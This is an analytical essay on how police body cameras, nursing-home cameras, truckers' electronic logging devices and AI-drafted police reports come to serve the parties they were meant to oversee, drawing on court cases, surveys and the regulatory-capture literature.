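# How Oversight Instruments Come to Serve the Party They Were Meant to Watch

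## What it means for an oversight instrument to be captured

An oversight instrument is a tool or procedure that produces evidence about a party's conduct so that someone else can check it. Examples include police body cameras, truck drivers' activity logs, factory audits, hospital incident reports, and social platforms' transparency reports. Newer instruments for overseeing AI developers include published safety frameworks, incident databases, outside audits, monitoring of the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and methods for reading what a model represents internally. An instrument is captured when the party it oversees gains lasting use of it for that party's own interest and against the instrument's stated purpose.

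A Baltimore case shows how little can separate a police camera that checks officers from one that serves them. In January 2017 Officer Richard Pinheiro put a can with a plastic bag inside it into a pile of rubbish in a back yard. He walked to the pavement, switched on his body camera, and went back to film himself appearing to find a bag of capsules. The camera also saved the thirty seconds before he switched it on, according to WVTF radio's *Baltimore police officer indicted on charges of misconduct, fabricating evidence* (2018). A man who could not post $50,000 bail spent seven months in jail, and The Intercept (2017) reported that he got out only after the public defender's office sent the video to the state's attorney. Pinheiro said he had been re-enacting a find to avoid discipline for not having filmed it. A judge convicted him of fabricating evidence and misconduct in office, and Maryland's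 Court of Special Appeals upheld the verdict in *Pinheiro v. State* (2020).

Without those thirty seconds, the same camera would have produced a clean video of an officer finding drugs, useful only for convicting the man in jail. Prosecutors do mostly use footage against citizens. *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts* (Merola, Lum and colleagues, 2016) surveyed American state prosecutors' offices and found that, of those in places with cameras, 92.6% had used the video to prosecute a private citizen and 8.3% to prosecute a police officer. The paper warns against comparing the two figures directly, since far more citizens than officers face prosecution each year. Using video to prosecute people also does not in itself mean the cameras have been captured. Some of those people are guilty, and *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) found that the arrival of cameras in North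 Carolina cut incarceration rates for Black people by 10.5%.

### The parties and the three forms

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He argues that publishing information is not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to look at it. For an oversight instrument, the actor is the overseen party, whose conduct the instrument is meant to check, and the forum is the overseer. Oversight also involves two other roles. The protected party is the people the oversight is meant to benefit, such as civilians, workers, patients or users. The custodian holds the raw record and decides who may see it.

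Suppose a nursing home installs cameras in its corridors after a scandal over rough handling of residents. The home is the overseen party, the residents are the protected party, and a state inspector is the overseer. The home also stores the video, which makes it the custodian of evidence against itself. It can capture the cameras in three ways.

Withholding means collecting evidence and keeping it from those who could act on it. For example, a camera films an aide dragging a resident down the corridor. The resident's family asks for the video, but the manager refuses, saying that other residents are in the frame, which may be true. The system deletes the file after thirty days.

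False assurance means using the instrument's output to clear the overseen party of faults it still has. For example, a care home where staff handle residents roughly at night pays a consultant to review ten hours of daytime footage each quarter, then hangs the clean reports in the lobby.

Redirection means using the record to watch, discipline or prosecute the people the instrument was meant to protect. For example, a resident who complained to the inspector gets a letter evicting her for aggressive behaviour, with stills from the corridor camera attached.

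The manager can do all three, and they reinforce each other. For example, more people will believe a clean report when only the manager can see the footage.

### Failure, gaming and function creep

A dirty lens on a nursing home's camera protects the home from scrutiny about as well as a manager who hides the video. But if the home did nothing to cause the problem and cleaning the lens would fix it, the camera has failed without being captured. Most oversight instruments fail in this way to some degree. The failure becomes capture if the manager learns that the lens is dirty and leaves it that way because complaints have dropped.

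Gaming is harder to tell apart. Suppose the inspector owned the cameras, and the aides learned to do their rough handling in the bathrooms. The evidence would mislead, yet the instrument would still be in the inspector's hands and she could move a camera. The difference lies in who can correct the thing. Real cases can sit close to the line. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 professionals who work with algorithmic systems, and one of them described colleagues making mass changes to records to meet their performance targets, then changing them back after the audit. Those employees could write to the record but did not run the audit, so this is gaming. Had their management run both, it would be capture. (The title of that survey uses "capture" in an unrelated sense, which the authors take from the computing scholar Philip Agre: the reorganising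 of work so that computers can track it.)

An oversight instrument can also be gamed from inside the government that runs it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that uses AI for administrative decisions and builds a review layer to keep them lawful. The layer marks each action Pass or Flag, and has to draw its own boundary in contested cases, where an action is neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible. When power changes hands, there is a probability δ that the successor is an autocrat, who inherits the layer and can probe it by revising a submission until it passes. Once the system deters blatant violations, reforms that make it both more auditable and more standardised can raise the danger in the model, because a stable boundary is easier to learn. Since this is a formal model with a stylised example, it shows that the mechanism is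 coherent but not how often it occurs.

Function creep is the usual name for a system's growth beyond its original purpose. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines it as a change in the proper work of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute, and notes that people use the term to criticise. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that repurposing is normal for algorithmic systems and that calling it an exception is misleading. That may be true, but a new purpose need not be a bad one. If the police ask the nursing home for its corridor video to identify a burglar, the residents benefit from a use that nobody planned. A second use amounts to redirection when it serves the overseen party against the people the system was meant to protect, as the eviction letter does.

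### From captured regulators to captured instruments

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. The article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", though it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

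In Stigler's account, the industry acquires the state's power to coerce. It prefers rules that keep rivals out, hold back substitutes or fix prices, because a cash subsidy would attract new firms to share it. His example was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks serving a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks serving two or more, which competed with trains. Across 48 states, the limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (and trucks therefore less of a threat) and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation. This is decent evidence that interest groups influenced the limits, although an honest regulator would also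 consider road quality. A later assessment in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Whoever captures a camera or an audit report gains control over what other people know, but no power to coerce them. Economists after Stigler came closer to describing this with three-tier models of a government, a regulator who gathers information for it, and a firm that knows its own costs. The regulator may observe a signal of those costs. Reporting it would reduce the firm's profit, so the firm is willing to pay the regulator to hide it.

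*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models capture without bribes or threats. The firm's costs are either low or high, and a signal correctly identifies which with probability μ, so μ = ½ is pure noise. The regulator can spend an amount m to produce a signal of quality μ<sub>R</sub>, or use a free but less accurate one from the firm, of quality μ<sub>F</sub>, where ½ ≤ μ<sub>F</sub> < μ<sub>R</sub>. The government pays the regulator w = m for a report and cannot tell how accurate it is. A regulator who produces its own signal is left with w − m = 0, while one who passes on the firm's signal keeps all of m. The firm also gains, because a less accurate signal leaves a low-cost firm with more of its profit. One of the paper's examples is a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, for which the US workplace safety regulator relied on industry consultants' estimate of $1 billion in compliance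 costs. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million.

Soft capture still needs a regulator who prefers the easy option, but an instrument can be captured without one. The inspector in the nursing home example can be honest, diligent and well funded and still see only what the manager shows her, so the usual remedies for a captured agency (better pay, limits on moving to industry jobs) do not solve the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that favour regulatory capture, with AI tools as a prime example. Oversight instruments are supposed to close that information gap, which makes them worth capturing.

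Another difference is that the signal in the three-tier models concerns only the firm, while a camera or a log also records the protected party, which makes redirection possible. But a record that survives can change hands. The Baltimore video became useful for oversight once it reached a public defender.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that a claim of capture should meet three requirements. It should define the public interest in a form that evidence or argument could overturn. It should show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. And it should show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough, because coincidence, mistakes and bureaucratic drift can also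 produce benefits. Carpenter and Moss reject Stigler's proposal to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, citing the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

Carpenter and Moss's treatment of a famous letter shows how strict their standard is. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission enforcing the act satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railways, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The letter describes false assurance clearly, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains one interested observer's prediction and no direct evidence of how the commission behaved.

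*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", with some justification. Carpenter and Moss concede that even for their best American candidate for capture, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the evidence falls short of proving the industry's action and intent. According to Stigler, the board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

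A camera programme or an audit scheme usually has a purpose stated in a statute, funding request or press release, so one can compare its later use with that purpose. This is easier than judging it against the public interest, which people can argue about indefinitely. Intent is still hard to establish, but there is often evidence of the overseen party's part in the change, such as who wrote the deletion policy, refused the request or picked the auditor. If the only evidence is that the overseen party benefited, capture is plausible but not established.

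Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the compromised regulation than with none, and strong when scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely would serve the public better. If the nursing home's cameras protect residents during the day but the manager hides the night footage, removing the cameras would be the wrong response.

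Evidence of capture comes in three grades. Capture is documented when it has happened in practice, demonstrated when an experiment has shown it to be possible, and argued when someone has reasoned that it could occur but nobody has observed it. Peterson's model belongs to the argued grade, as does Olney's letter if read as evidence about the commission. An experiment that finds a way to capture an instrument cannot prove that anyone with a reason to use it has done so. This limit matters for AI tools, some of which are too new to have much of a history.

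Five questions help to locate control over an instrument, whatever its age:

- Who holds the record? Usually the organisation that it describes. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 88% of respondents said that people inside their organisation defined what it recorded, and only 16% named outsiders as primarily responsible. The sample came from an online recruitment platform and most respondents had five years' experience or less, so the exact figures deserve little weight.
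- Who pays? Soft capture needs no bribe. It is enough that the overseen party supplies the evidence for free and that the overseer would have to spend money to get anything better.
- Who may read it? Bovens's forum has to be somebody in particular, with access to enough of the record to ask an awkward question.
- Who decides what follows? An inspector who can read everything and change nothing gives the overseen party little to fear, unless she can take what she has read to someone with more power.
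- What else does the record reveal? Records kept to hold an organisation to account also tend to contain its workers, customers or patients. Only 18% of the respondents in the same survey thought that re-use of the data was a concern.

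## Police body cameras

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old. The officer wore no camera, and accounts of Brown's last moments conflicted. Protests spread across the United States, and body cameras became the one reform that almost everybody could support. Brown's mother asked Missouri's legislators to require them, and President Obama requested $263 million for cameras and training. Ballotpedia's *Police body camera use in the United States* quotes Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought cameras could be a "win-win", protecting the public from misconduct and officers from false accusations.

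New York's programme began earlier and had a clearer purpose. In 2013 the federal judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the city's police were stopping and frisking people unconstitutionally, and ordered them to try out body cameras. She expected the cameras to provide an objective record of stops, encourage lawful and respectful behaviour on both sides, and give people who complained more than their own word against an officer's.

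In *The Body Camera*, the civil rights lawyer Alec Karakatsanis gives a different account of the cameras' origins. Drawing on internal documents, public statements and industry materials, he argues that police departments and manufacturers had wanted cameras for years before Ferguson and lacked only the public money. He says police wanted video evidence that they could create, edit and release when they chose, while manufacturers wanted the contracts that would follow for storage, analytics and software. In a passage that Tamar Sarai quotes in an interview with him for the news site Prism, Karakatsanis writes that those contracts are worth far more than the cameras themselves. On his account, Brown's death gave both groups a way to present a surveillance tool to the public as a reform.

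If he is right, the cameras belonged to the police from the start, so police had no need to capture them. But the public paid for an oversight instrument, so it is fair to judge the programmes as one. His history also makes the police sound more united than they were. Chiefs may have wanted cameras that patrol officers dreaded. New York's department took more than two years after Scheindlin's ruling even to commission a survey of what residents wanted. In a separate survey by New York University, officers worried that video would give a different version of events from the one people would otherwise hear.

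### Five decisions about a recording

The investigative newsroom ProPublica spent more than six months examining how police departments handle body camera footage, and published its findings in December 2023. Most of them concern New York City's police department, the largest municipal force in the country, and show how much depends on a few decisions that the department kept for itself.

An officer who chooses when to start recording can leave the beginning of an encounter off the video. New York's 2017 policy gave officers that choice, although residents had wanted filming from the start of every interaction. Washington, DC, gives officers less discretion. According to *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019), they must start recording as soon as the dispatcher sends them to a call, or when they begin any action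 on their own initiative. Under a rule like that, a missing video is itself a reason to ask questions. But the rule cannot guarantee useful footage. When New York officers shot Miguel Richards in his bedroom in 2017, the camera with probably the best view recorded very little because the officer's arm blocked it as he held up his flashlight.

The next decision is whether an officer may watch the video before giving his account. New York allowed this even when the officer was the subject of a complaint. The argument for it is that people remember violent events badly, so an account that matches the video will contain fewer honest mistakes. Prosecutors also have a reason to like the practice, since 44% of lead prosecutors in a 2016 survey by Merola and colleagues expected cameras to produce minor discrepancies between testimony and video. But an officer who has watched the video also knows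 what it missed. Suppose he says that a suspect reached inside his jacket. If he writes that before watching, the video may confirm or refute it, but if he watches first, he may already know that the suspect's hands were out of frame. Having the officer write an account, watch the video and then add a supplement would keep most of the accuracy without giving him this advantage.

Deletion is less of a problem than one might expect, at least for footage that reaches a prosecutor. Nearly 60% of the jurisdictions in the same survey had no policy on how long to store it, but of those that did, 61% kept it for more than five years after the case ended. Finding footage can be harder. New York's department did not catalogue its footage systematically, and its cameras recorded no location data, so a complainant who did not know the officer's name or badge number might never see the video. The city's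 Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against the police, relied on the department to search for footage. In early 2020 the board reported that in nearly one in five cases the department had said that footage did not exist when it did. Some of these errors were probably due to disorganisation, but the department could have fixed that and benefited from leaving it in place.

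After a camera records an incident, somebody has to release the video. In 2020 New York's police promised to publish footage of "critical incidents" within 30 days. By December 2023 there had been 380 such incidents, and the department had met the deadline twice. It pointed to a caveat in an internal order that lets it withhold footage because of laws or department policy. ProPublica also counted 79 police killings nationwide in June 2022 with body-camera footage. A year and a half later, police had released footage in 33 of them. South Carolina was the first state to require cameras, and the same law exempts the footage from public-records requests.

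Releasing part of a video can mislead the public more than releasing none of it. In the Richards case, the department published an edited video a week after the shooting, and the commissioner called the officers' restraint "nothing short of exceptional". The video stopped at the gunshots. A legal charity sued, and in 2019 a judge ordered the department to hand over the rest. It showed officers handcuffing Richards as he lay bleeding and flipping him over so roughly that his head hit the floor. More than three minutes passed before anyone gave him first aid. The department had argued that it blurred footage to protect the privacy of Richards and his family, but his parents said in affidavits that nobody had asked them and that they wanted the footage published in full. Privacy is a real problem with film shot inside people's homes, but here the department invoked it against the parents' wishes.

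Delays in sharing footage can also decide a disciplinary case. For years the department withheld footage from the review board until it had finished its own investigation, which often took more than a year. State law gives the board 18 months from an incident to bring disciplinary charges. An officer killed Kawaski Trawick in his Bronx apartment in April 2019, and the board received the full video in January 2021, about three months after that deadline. The board got the video only because a judge had ordered the department to release it to the same legal charity, finding that the department was withholding it "in bad faith". In September 2023 the police department's own judge recommended no discipline because the charges came too late, although she had "serious doubts" about the decisions of the officer who shot Trawick. That December, weeks after ProPublica asked about the practice, the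 department agreed to send the board footage within 90 days of a request.

The last decision is what happens to the officer, and in New York, as in almost every American city, the head of the police makes it. The department's investigators studied the Richards footage and concluded that the shooting was justified because Richards was armed with a knife and an imitation gun. But they also found that he "was contained and posed no immediate threat", and recommended disciplinary charges against two officers for acting without a supervisor's permission. The commissioner overruled them and docked the officers three days' holiday for stopping for pizza on the way to the call.

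Routine supervision was no stricter. A federal court monitor examined a sample of stop-and-frisk encounters that supervisors had already reviewed on video. The supervisors had approved every stop, but the monitor watched the same footage and found 37% of the stops unconstitutional. The supervisors' reviews gave false assurance, because the department could truthfully report that it had reviewed the video and found no problems.

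New York is one of the best-documented cases of capture. A court order states what the cameras were for, but the department wrote the recording policy, refused requests for footage and opposed a bill to give the review board direct access. In one case, a judge found that the department had acted in bad faith. Most of the detail comes from a single newsroom, but the court rulings and the monitor's report support the most serious findings. Other cities use similar cameras differently. After Chicago tried to withhold video of a 2014 police killing, it gave its civilian oversight board a direct login to the footage. The board now regularly publishes videos and has used them to get officers fired. Scheindlin has since said that the police should not be the sole custodian of their own video. The same problem arises when AI developers keep a model's reasoning hidden.

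### Whether cameras change behaviour

Karakatsanis notes that American police killed more people in each year after George Floyd's murder in 2020 than in the year before, while departments bought hundreds of thousands more cameras. That is weak evidence, and randomised trials are a better guide, because nobody knows how many people police would have killed without the cameras.

The trial that did most to raise hopes began in February 2012 in Rialto, California, a city of 100,000 people. Over a year, researchers, including the city's police chief, randomly assigned officers to wear cameras on 489 shifts and to work without them on 499. Officers used force 8 times on camera shifts and 17 times on the others. Complaints fell from 24 in the previous year to 3.

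These numbers are small. The rate of force on shifts without cameras was 2.08 times the rate on shifts with them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 4.78, so the main model's result was consistent with no effect. A second comparison, of force per 1,000 contacts with the public, was statistically significant. The drop in complaints came from a comparison of one year with the next, and two of the three complaints arose on camera shifts. The same 54 officers worked both kinds of shift, so habits formed while filming may have carried over to shifts without cameras. That would make the true effect larger than the trial could show, but it also makes it hard to separate the cameras' effect from that of anything else that changed in Rialto that year.

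In Washington's far bigger trial, Yokum and colleagues assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and none to another 1,035, then followed both groups for at least seven months. Their best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the data are consistent with anything from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints and arrests for disorderly conduct did not change significantly either. Officers with cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos each a year, compared with 14 for the others. The researchers could not rule out some spillover, since about a third of calls brought officers from both groups, but force and complaints did not fall in either group after the cameras arrived.

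Results elsewhere vary. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department review of programmes, lists a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in which complaints fell but the use of force rose. Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2022), in *De-escalation technology*, found that cameras reduced force, handcuffing and arrests in a Brazilian experiment. They argue that earlier trials missed such effects because their designs were too coarse. Cameras seem to restrain officers sometimes, but not reliably.

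These findings don't show whether the cameras have come to serve the police. Cameras can fail to deter misconduct without serving the police, and a department whose cameras calm most encounters can still have a few videos it wants to hide. But the two problems may be connected, because cameras deter only officers who expect somebody to watch the video and act on it. In 2017 a camera recorded the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on the neck of a handcuffed woman, and later that year on a 14-year-old boy. His supervisors had access to both videos and cleared him, and three years later he killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck.

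By contrast, the New Orleans police department, under federal oversight, hired four auditors to check that officers were filming and that supervisors were flagging bad behaviour. Use of force and complaints both fell, and the department credited the cameras together with the extra scrutiny. The results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the cameras and scrutiny caused the decline, because there was no control group and federal oversight was changing much else at the same time. New York had a similar programme of regular precinct-by-precinct reviews, which it quietly ended in 2022.

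### Whom the footage helps

Merola and colleagues found that 92.6% of prosecutors' offices had used body camera footage to prosecute a citizen and 8.3% had used it to prosecute an officer, a gap that critics of the cameras often quote. The survey went to 1,005 offices, and 321 replied. Offices reported whether they had ever used footage in each way, so an office that had done so once counts the same as one that does so every day.

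The gap between the two figures is weak evidence of bias, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an office charges 2,000 civilians a year and one police officer every ten years, and uses footage in half of its cases, whoever the defendant is. After one year with cameras, it will almost certainly have used footage against a civilian, but the chance that it has used footage against an officer is about 5%, rising to about 10% after two years. Even-handed offices could therefore have produced figures close to the real ones, especially as only 42.1% of the offices working with footage had done so for more than a year. To show bias, one would need to compare how often prosecutors charge officers and civilians when similar videos appear to show them committing a crime.

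In the survey, 62.7% of lead prosecutors expected footage to help the prosecution more than the defence, and 62.3% expected it to make plea bargains more frequent or likely. This fits Karakatsanis's complaint that footage mostly serves to extract quick guilty pleas from poor people, though prosecutors would also expect these results if the people on film were guilty. Discussing the survey in an interview with the Bureau of Justice Assistance, co-author Cynthia Lum said that prosecutors mostly use video to prosecute people for crimes, which might surprise those who think of cameras as a way to hold police accountable.

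Unequal access to footage is better evidence of a problem than unequal prosecutions. Henry, Rojek and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras*, surveyed American police agencies and found that 91.6% of the 699 that replied had cameras. Of those with cameras, 81.5% had written policies for sharing footage with prosecutors, and 68.5% sent it through a cloud system. New York's review board, meanwhile, submitted written requests for footage to a liaison unit, which passed them to the police department's lawyers. In May 2020 the board sent 212 requests and received 33 responses. Before watching a video, its investigators had to agree not to pursue any unrelated misconduct they saw in it.

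Yet the board wanted more footage, not fewer cameras. When its investigators had video, they were about twice as likely to be able to decide a complaint on its merits instead of closing it as inconclusive. This was a major change for an agency whose cases had often ended in one person's word against another's, and it is the best argument for cameras in the New York record. But an internal board memo warned that oversight had grown steadily worse during the camera programme because footage was being withheld. Both can be true, since the more useful a video is to investigators, the more an officer with something to hide gains from withholding it.

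Video can help even when nobody files a complaint. Harrington and Shaffer found that cameras reduced the incarceration of Black people in North Carolina, and they attribute this to prosecutors being able to check police reports against video. Without video, even an experienced prosecutor depends on the police report and may absorb its biases. Video can also clear an officer of a false complaint, which is the benefit many police agencies value most. That assurance is justified, provided the officer is in fact innocent and somebody outside the department can see the video.

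### Reports written by AI

Police reports are becoming less independent of body camera recordings. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, which turns a camera's audio into a written report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described the process in July 2025. A version of ChatGPT processes the audio but not the video, and writes a narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in or delete. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that he has reviewed it, and copies it into his report. The original draft disappears when he closes the window.

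Axon designed Draft One so that the remaining logs show that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words were his. One of its product managers told a panel that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports that Draft One had helped to write. Palm Beach County's sheriff found more than 3,000 by searching for a disclosure sentence that his office required. Axon knew more than its customers did, because it had been keeping its own record of which reports used the product.

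In a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company defended the practice by saying that police have only ever saved the final report, and that an officer must review and approve every one. But the drafts officers used to discard were entirely their own work, whereas Draft One writes part of the report and leaves no record of which part. EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts his report could say the AI wrote that part, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. The deletion is documented, but EFF cites no case of an officer using it to escape blame.

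AI-drafted reports have also contained errors. In January 2026, one in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because the camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) points out that this kind of mistake is harmless because everyone notices it. A plausible sentence with one wrong preposition is much more dangerous. An officer who starts from a draft based on his own recording also loses the chance to write down what he remembers before the recording influences him, which is the same problem as letting him watch the video first.

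The time savings used to justify AI-drafted reports are doubtful. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) repeats Axon's claim that Draft One halves the time it takes to write a report, and says departments in Michigan are considering buying it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a study by Ian Adams and colleagues that found AI did not make report writing faster.

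Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept police reports written with AI. Utah requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification that he has checked the text. California went further with a law, in force since January 2026, that requires departments to name the AI program in the report and keep the first draft for as long as the final version. The law lets police keep using the tool but reverses a design choice that favoured them, which was to let the first draft disappear.

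### Faces and federal agents

A body camera points away from the officer, so it mostly records other people. This matters more with face recognition, which can turn a video of how an officer behaved into a list of everyone he met. *Law Enforcement's Pairing of Facial Recognition Technology with Body-Worn Cameras Escalates Privacy Concerns*, published in *Virginia Law Review Online* in 2019, warned that companies were racing to combine the two and that half of American adults were already in a police face-recognition network. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Looking for people wanted for serious crimes is a new use of the camera but not obviously a bad one. Face recognition would become redirection if police used it to identify people protesting against them, as Karakatsanis fears.

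Software could also search the footage for misconduct, which would partly solve the problem that nobody has time to watch it. Few departments have tried this so far. In the survey by Henry and colleagues, 3% of agencies had adopted AI tools for reviewing video.

In immigration enforcement, the dispute is again about whether agents must film at all. In October 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, ordered immigration agents there to wear cameras and switch them on, after they had used tear gas in the city's streets. In her opinion the next month, in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, she found that footage contradicted the agents' accounts of why they had used force. One video showed an agent giving ChatGPT a short description and some images and asking it to write his report. The footage discredited the agents' reports only because a court could make the government hand it over. By the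 time Ellis issued the opinion, an appeals court had paused her wider injunction as too broad.

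## Activity logs: truck drivers' hours and workers who use AI

Police officers and federal agents can often choose when their cameras start recording. American long-haul truck drivers lost a similar choice in December 2017, when the government began requiring most trucks to carry an electronic logging device that connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. The rule was meant to keep exhausted drivers off the road, but trucking companies could also use the device to watch their drivers, and some used it to press tired drivers to keep going.

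### Why drivers falsified their logbooks

Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since the late 1930s to protect drivers and others on the road from fatigue. *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2011), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit on an early version of the electronic logging device, explains how the rules work. Drivers account for all their time as driving, on duty but not driving (at a loading dock, for example), resting in the truck's sleeper berth, or off duty. The rules limit driving time each day (now to 11 hours), total time on duty each day, and time on duty over a week. They also require a minimum period off duty.

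For decades drivers wrote all this down in paper logbooks and passed copies to their employers, who kept them for six months. By 2003 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, had concluded that falsification was widespread.

Drivers falsify their logs largely because of how companies pay them. Levinson (2023), in *'Data Driven' Review*, notes that most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile. Time spent waiting at a loading dock is often unpaid, yet it can count against the hours a driver may legally work. Suppose a driver earns 50 cents a mile, averages 50 miles an hour and waits four hours for a warehouse to load his truck. The wait costs him $100, and if he logs it honestly, he also loses working time he could have used to earn the money back. With a paper log, he can record the four hours as sleep and drive later into the night.

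Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, has studied truckers since 2011. In *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), an interview with Phenomenal World, she says companies want drivers to follow the rules but will encourage them to break the rules if that is necessary to move freight quickly. She puts drivers' annual pay at $47,000, less than half its 1980 level, which makes it hard for them to turn down miles.

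### What the device records

FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), the rule that created the current mandate, requires the device to take its readings from the truck's engine computer. It logs the time, location, mileage, engine hours and driver's identity when the engine starts or stops, when the driver changes status, and at least once an hour while the truck is moving. Nobody can shorten the driving time it has recorded. The driver can correct other entries, and the company can propose corrections for the driver to confirm, but the original record is kept.

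Only driving time is logged automatically, though. The driver enters whether he spent a stop loading, resting or off duty, so he can still log those four hours at the warehouse as sleep. FMCSA therefore makes companies keep up to eight supporting documents for each working day, such as receipts and dispatch records.

FMCSA forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued those safety benefits at $572 million a year, less than a third of the rule's estimated costs of $1,836 million. The total estimated benefits exceeded the costs only because FMCSA also expected the rule to save $2,438 million in paperwork.

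### What companies built on top of it

The mandate requires less tracking than many drivers feared. The device doesn't have to track the truck in real time or carry messages. It gives a working truck's location only to within about a mile, or about ten miles when the driver is using the truck for personal trips. This reduced precision applies to the data that inspectors receive, but a company may collect more precise locations for itself, so a driver's employer can know more about his whereabouts than the government that required the device.

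Levy's 2022 book on truckers and surveillance, *Data Driven*, describes how companies came to use the mandate for their own purposes. She did most of her fieldwork between 2011 and 2014, at four trucking firms and about two dozen truck stops, and talked to many more drivers after the mandate took effect.

The first step was commercial, because a company that has to buy a logging device will often find it sold as one module of a "fleet management system". Levy, in *Labor Under Many Eyes*, compares this to a law requiring every worker to own a phone for making calls. Nearly every phone on sale also has a camera and a location tracker, so the law would in effect make every worker carry a smartphone. The rest of the fleet management system can show a driver's speed, his fuel use and whether he has left the recommended route. Some systems include a camera that checks his eyelids for signs of sleepiness.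 Since the company has already paid for these features, it may as well use them.

The next step was to use the data on drivers while they were still on the road. In 2013 the trucking magazine Land Line printed messages between a dispatcher and a driver, which Levy reproduces in her book. In an interview for Overdrive's *Truckers 'canaries' in the tech coal mine*, she explains that the dispatcher could see the driver's log from the office and messaged him, at times once a minute, to get moving. When the driver replied that he was asleep, the dispatcher told him he still had hours left. When he said he couldn't drive because of a bad storm, the dispatcher answered, according to a review of the book in Jotwell, that the Weather Channel showed only a small rain shower. The hours rules set a maximum so that tired people could stop, but the dispatcher treated the unused hours as proof that the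 driver was fit to go on.

Others wanted the data too. Insurers can use it to judge risk, and companies that sell overnight parking can use it to find customers. The trucking press called this a "gold rush", and Levy remarks that truckers were the only ones who didn't stand to gain.

The dispatcher's messages date from four years before the mandate, when companies were buying these systems by choice. So the mandate did not create this kind of pressure, but it gave every company without the equipment a reason to buy it. According to Levy, regulators acknowledged that many firms would comply by buying the fuller systems, and based some of their cost-benefit calculations on those systems. Large firms supported the mandate partly because it would burden their smaller rivals more, the kind of motive Stigler saw behind the truck weight limits of the 1930s.

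A survey commissioned by the regulator found less harassment than Levy's account might suggest. For FMCSA's *Attitudes of Truck Drivers and Carriers* (2014), researchers questioned drivers at truck stops, some with electronic logs and some with paper ones, about 14 kinds of dealings with their companies. Only 2% of the drivers with electronic logs had experienced something they considered harassment and blamed on the hours-logging function. The researchers made 28 comparisons between the two groups and found four significant differences, two of which favoured electronic logs. Drivers with electronic logs were more likely to be paid for customers' delays (63% against 53%) and to have managers who asked customers for more realistic schedules. But they were more likely to wait unpaid between loads, and 37% had their time off interrupted at a bad moment at least once a month, compared with 23%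 of drivers with paper logs.

The survey also asked about four events related to logging hours and labour. Among drivers with electronic logs, 39% had experienced at least one at their current company, compared with 19% of those with paper logs. Most of the gap came from companies asking why a truck wasn't moving, or changing the status in a driver's log. That fits Levy's account of what companies do with the data. The survey doesn't support the idea that most drivers feel harassed by this, but that finding depends heavily on what drivers mean by harassment, since 42% said that nothing on the list of 14 would count. FMCSA also needed a reassuring answer, because a court had just struck down its previous rule over harassment. In 2014, a driver who hated electronic logs could also still look for a company that used paper.

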